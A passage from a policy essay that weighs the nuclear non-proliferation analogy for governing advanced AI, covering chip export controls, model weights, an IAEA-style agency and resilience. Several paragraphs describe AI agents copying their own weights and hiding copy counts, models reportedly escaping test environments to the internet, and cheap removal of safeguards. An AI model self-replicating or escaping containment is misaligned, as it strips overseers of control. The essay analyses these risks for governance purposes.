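The similarity weakens over time. Physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs, but the number of chips needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as methods improve. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 40,000 chips today (another invented number). If methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, training the same model will take about 500 chips in four years. At the tenfold rate in another estimate they cite, it will take only four chips. A limit that covers only giant data centres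 today would eventually have to cover computers in universities and hospitals.

Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind for as long as they work, because the leader benefits from better methods too. But the risk of losing control depends on whether anyone builds a model above a fixed level of danger, and chip controls can at best delay that. Chip use is also harder to inspect than uranium enrichment. Dust from a centrifuge plant can reveal how far someone has enriched uranium, but a data centre that has trained a forbidden model looks much like one that has been answering customers' questions.

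Governments have already tried export controls on chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. It would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation", according to NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank.

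After Trump allowed the chip maker Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that this was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the comparison. He has long argued that cutting off chip sales to China gives Chinese chip makers a protected market and reduces American influence over how the world builds AI.

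Amodei's comparison is overdone. In it, North Korea receives a finished weapon, while China would get parts for something it already makes. Selling centrifuges to a country that already has some would be a closer comparison. Huang's warning also has some support in nuclear history. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the atomic research it had helped with during the war, and Britain tested its own bomb six years later. But the ban did delay Britain, which had to spend those years catching up. Huang's argument is also about who leads the industry, and it doesn't cover whether slower progress in China, or anywhere else, would leave more time to learn how to control these systems.

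### From four years to four months

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb and spied for the Soviet Union, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb. They exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the Trinity test. Even with the design, they still had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium.

Someone who steals an AI model has much less left to do. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run it. The weights of a large model might fill a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running the copy still takes advanced chips, but perhaps eight instead of the tens of thousands used for training, and anyone with a credit card can rent them.

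Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so often nobody needs to steal them. Klyman and Piliero point out that little can then be done to stop a model from spreading. People can also remove its safeguards cheaply by training it a little more on data they choose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

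| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make more | A few countries | A few companies | Anyone with a copy |
| How much a builder needs | Set mostly by physics | Less each year | One copy |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, if they can find the chips | No |
| Can the supplier take it back? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not after an open release |

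The four-year gap reflects the Soviet Union having to build its own bomb, whereas the four-month gap depends on developers choosing to publish their models, which they could stop doing. Tests may also overstate what open models can do, since these models can do well on standard questions and worse on long tasks. But the comparison understates how widely AI models can spread. The number of nuclear powers rose from one to two in 1949 and did not reach five until 1964, while an open release can add thousands of holders of a model in a day.

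The four-month delay still helps against misuse, where people know what to repair. If a closed model turns out to be able to break into most banks, the banks have about four months to repair their software before anyone can download a similar model. The delay would help much less with a model that could escape human control, because four months is very little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years.

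One of the *Foreign Affairs* article's main objections to the nuclear analogy is that AI models can be released to the public. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes its claim that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a useful and improvable technology. The objection applies fully only to models with published weights, since a company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

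Bombs spread only when people spread them, but an AI agent that could copy its own weights to other computers would spread without any person deciding that it should. The agent might also hold the only record of how many copies existed. This difference matters most for loss of control. Uuk and colleagues found mixed evidence that current systems can copy themselves this way. If they become good at it, a treaty that binds only governments and companies will not be enough.

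### An atomic energy agency for AI

Several people building advanced AI want an international agency to inspect it. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful systems. The agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, test whether its systems met safety standards, and restrict how the developer could use them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also suggested the IAEA as a guide, and that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed an equivalent.

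The agency Altman proposed would be much stronger than the real IAEA, which mainly checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA doesn't license reactors, and it has no authority over what the nuclear powers do with their weapons. An agency that could tell OpenAI or a Chinese company not to use its newest system would be closer to the Baruch Plan, which failed.

Belfield, who now works at Google DeepMind, has proposed something closer to the NPT. Only countries that regulated AI well enough at home would be allowed to have powerful chips. This would give governments a reason to regulate, just as the NPT's offer of nuclear energy gave them a reason to accept inspectors. Enforcement is the weak point. The NPT worked as well as it did because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. For AI, the United States and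 China would have to refuse to sell chips to countries whose business they are competing for.

They would also have to agree on an inspector, and so far their positions differ. NIPP reports that Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. That July the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organization for cooperation on AI. The talks the two countries agreed to in September 2026 could narrow their differences, but an agency that only one of them supported would have little power over the other.

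AI Frontiers rejects the whole approach as "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology. That is a good argument against inspecting everyone who uses AI, which would be like inspecting everyone who uses electricity. It is a weaker argument against an agency that watches only the few companies able to train the most capable models. Those companies pose a different problem, because the IAEA deals with governments. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. Inspectors would need each government to give them access to its companies, which is one reason to begin with national laws. The nuclear scholars LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think that governing AI domestically is the harder and more urgent task.

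### No Hiroshima for AI

Everyone in the nuclear debate knew what a bomb does to a city. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the *Foreign Affairs* article, explains why the article's authors think AI is different. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed officials in Washington, but they were far from most people's experience and did no large-scale damage. The authors doubt that such incidents can produce the lasting political pressure that an oversight system needs, and they add that waiting for something worse would be too dangerous.

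This is probably right about the incidents so far, but it overstates the effect of Hiroshima. A disaster isn't enough by itself to produce an agreement. The Baruch Plan failed 16 months after the bombing, while the memory was still fresh. The NPT took effect almost 25 years after the bombing, and only after the Cuban missile crisis and China's first nuclear test had given the two superpowers a common reason to limit the number of nuclear states.

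Governments may not need a catastrophe before they agree to limit a dangerous technology. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before anyone had stationed one there. Twenty years later they agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly because scientists had measured the damage. These agreements were easier to reach than one on AI would be, because orbiting bombs had little military use and companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals, while nobody has a substitute for the most capable AI. But the ozone case suggests that a convincing measurement can sometimes persuade governments to act without a catastrophe, which is more hopeful than waiting for an AI disaster that people might not survive.

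### Limiting harm instead of limiting holders

Many critics of the nuclear model conclude that governments should accept the spread of AI and focus on how people use it. Klyman and Piliero suggest agreements about behaviour. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal companies' secrets through hacking, although neither could stop the other from learning how to do it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies, without limiting the ships themselves. A similar agreement could require countries to tell each other about AI incidents or large training runs.

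Agreements like these are easier to reach because they require less, and some have lasted. But they rely on each side being able to see what the other does. Klyman and Piliero also mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, as a possible model. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for the next two decades. Promises about behaviour also have a more basic limit, because a government can't promise how an AI system will behave if it has lost control of it.

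Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, make the fullest case for resilience. Resilience here means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. They argue that non-proliferation would need severe restrictions, which would still fail because training a capable model keeps getting cheaper. They also think non-proliferation would make society more fragile, because if everyone depended on a few permitted models, a single flaw could affect everyone at once and a few companies would have great power. They would rather improve defences at the point of attack, for example by having mail systems block convincing fake emails, whichever model wrote them.

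The point about a single flaw also complicates the many-holders calculation, and it is a real drawback of keeping AI in few hands. Resilience is also clearly the better approach to frequent, moderate harms, such as fraud and most hacking, because people can repair the damage and learn from it. But it depends on people being able to recover from each failure, and anyone who accepts premise 5 expects at least one that nobody recovers from. Resilience can only make such a failure less likely.

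The two approaches conflict less than their supporters suggest. Delaying the spread of a dangerous model helps only if defenders use the time to prepare. The approaches conflict mainly over open release. Publishing the weights of today's models has clear benefits, including letting outside researchers study them. But publication can't be undone, and a developer who holds back a model that might be able to escape human control can still publish it later.
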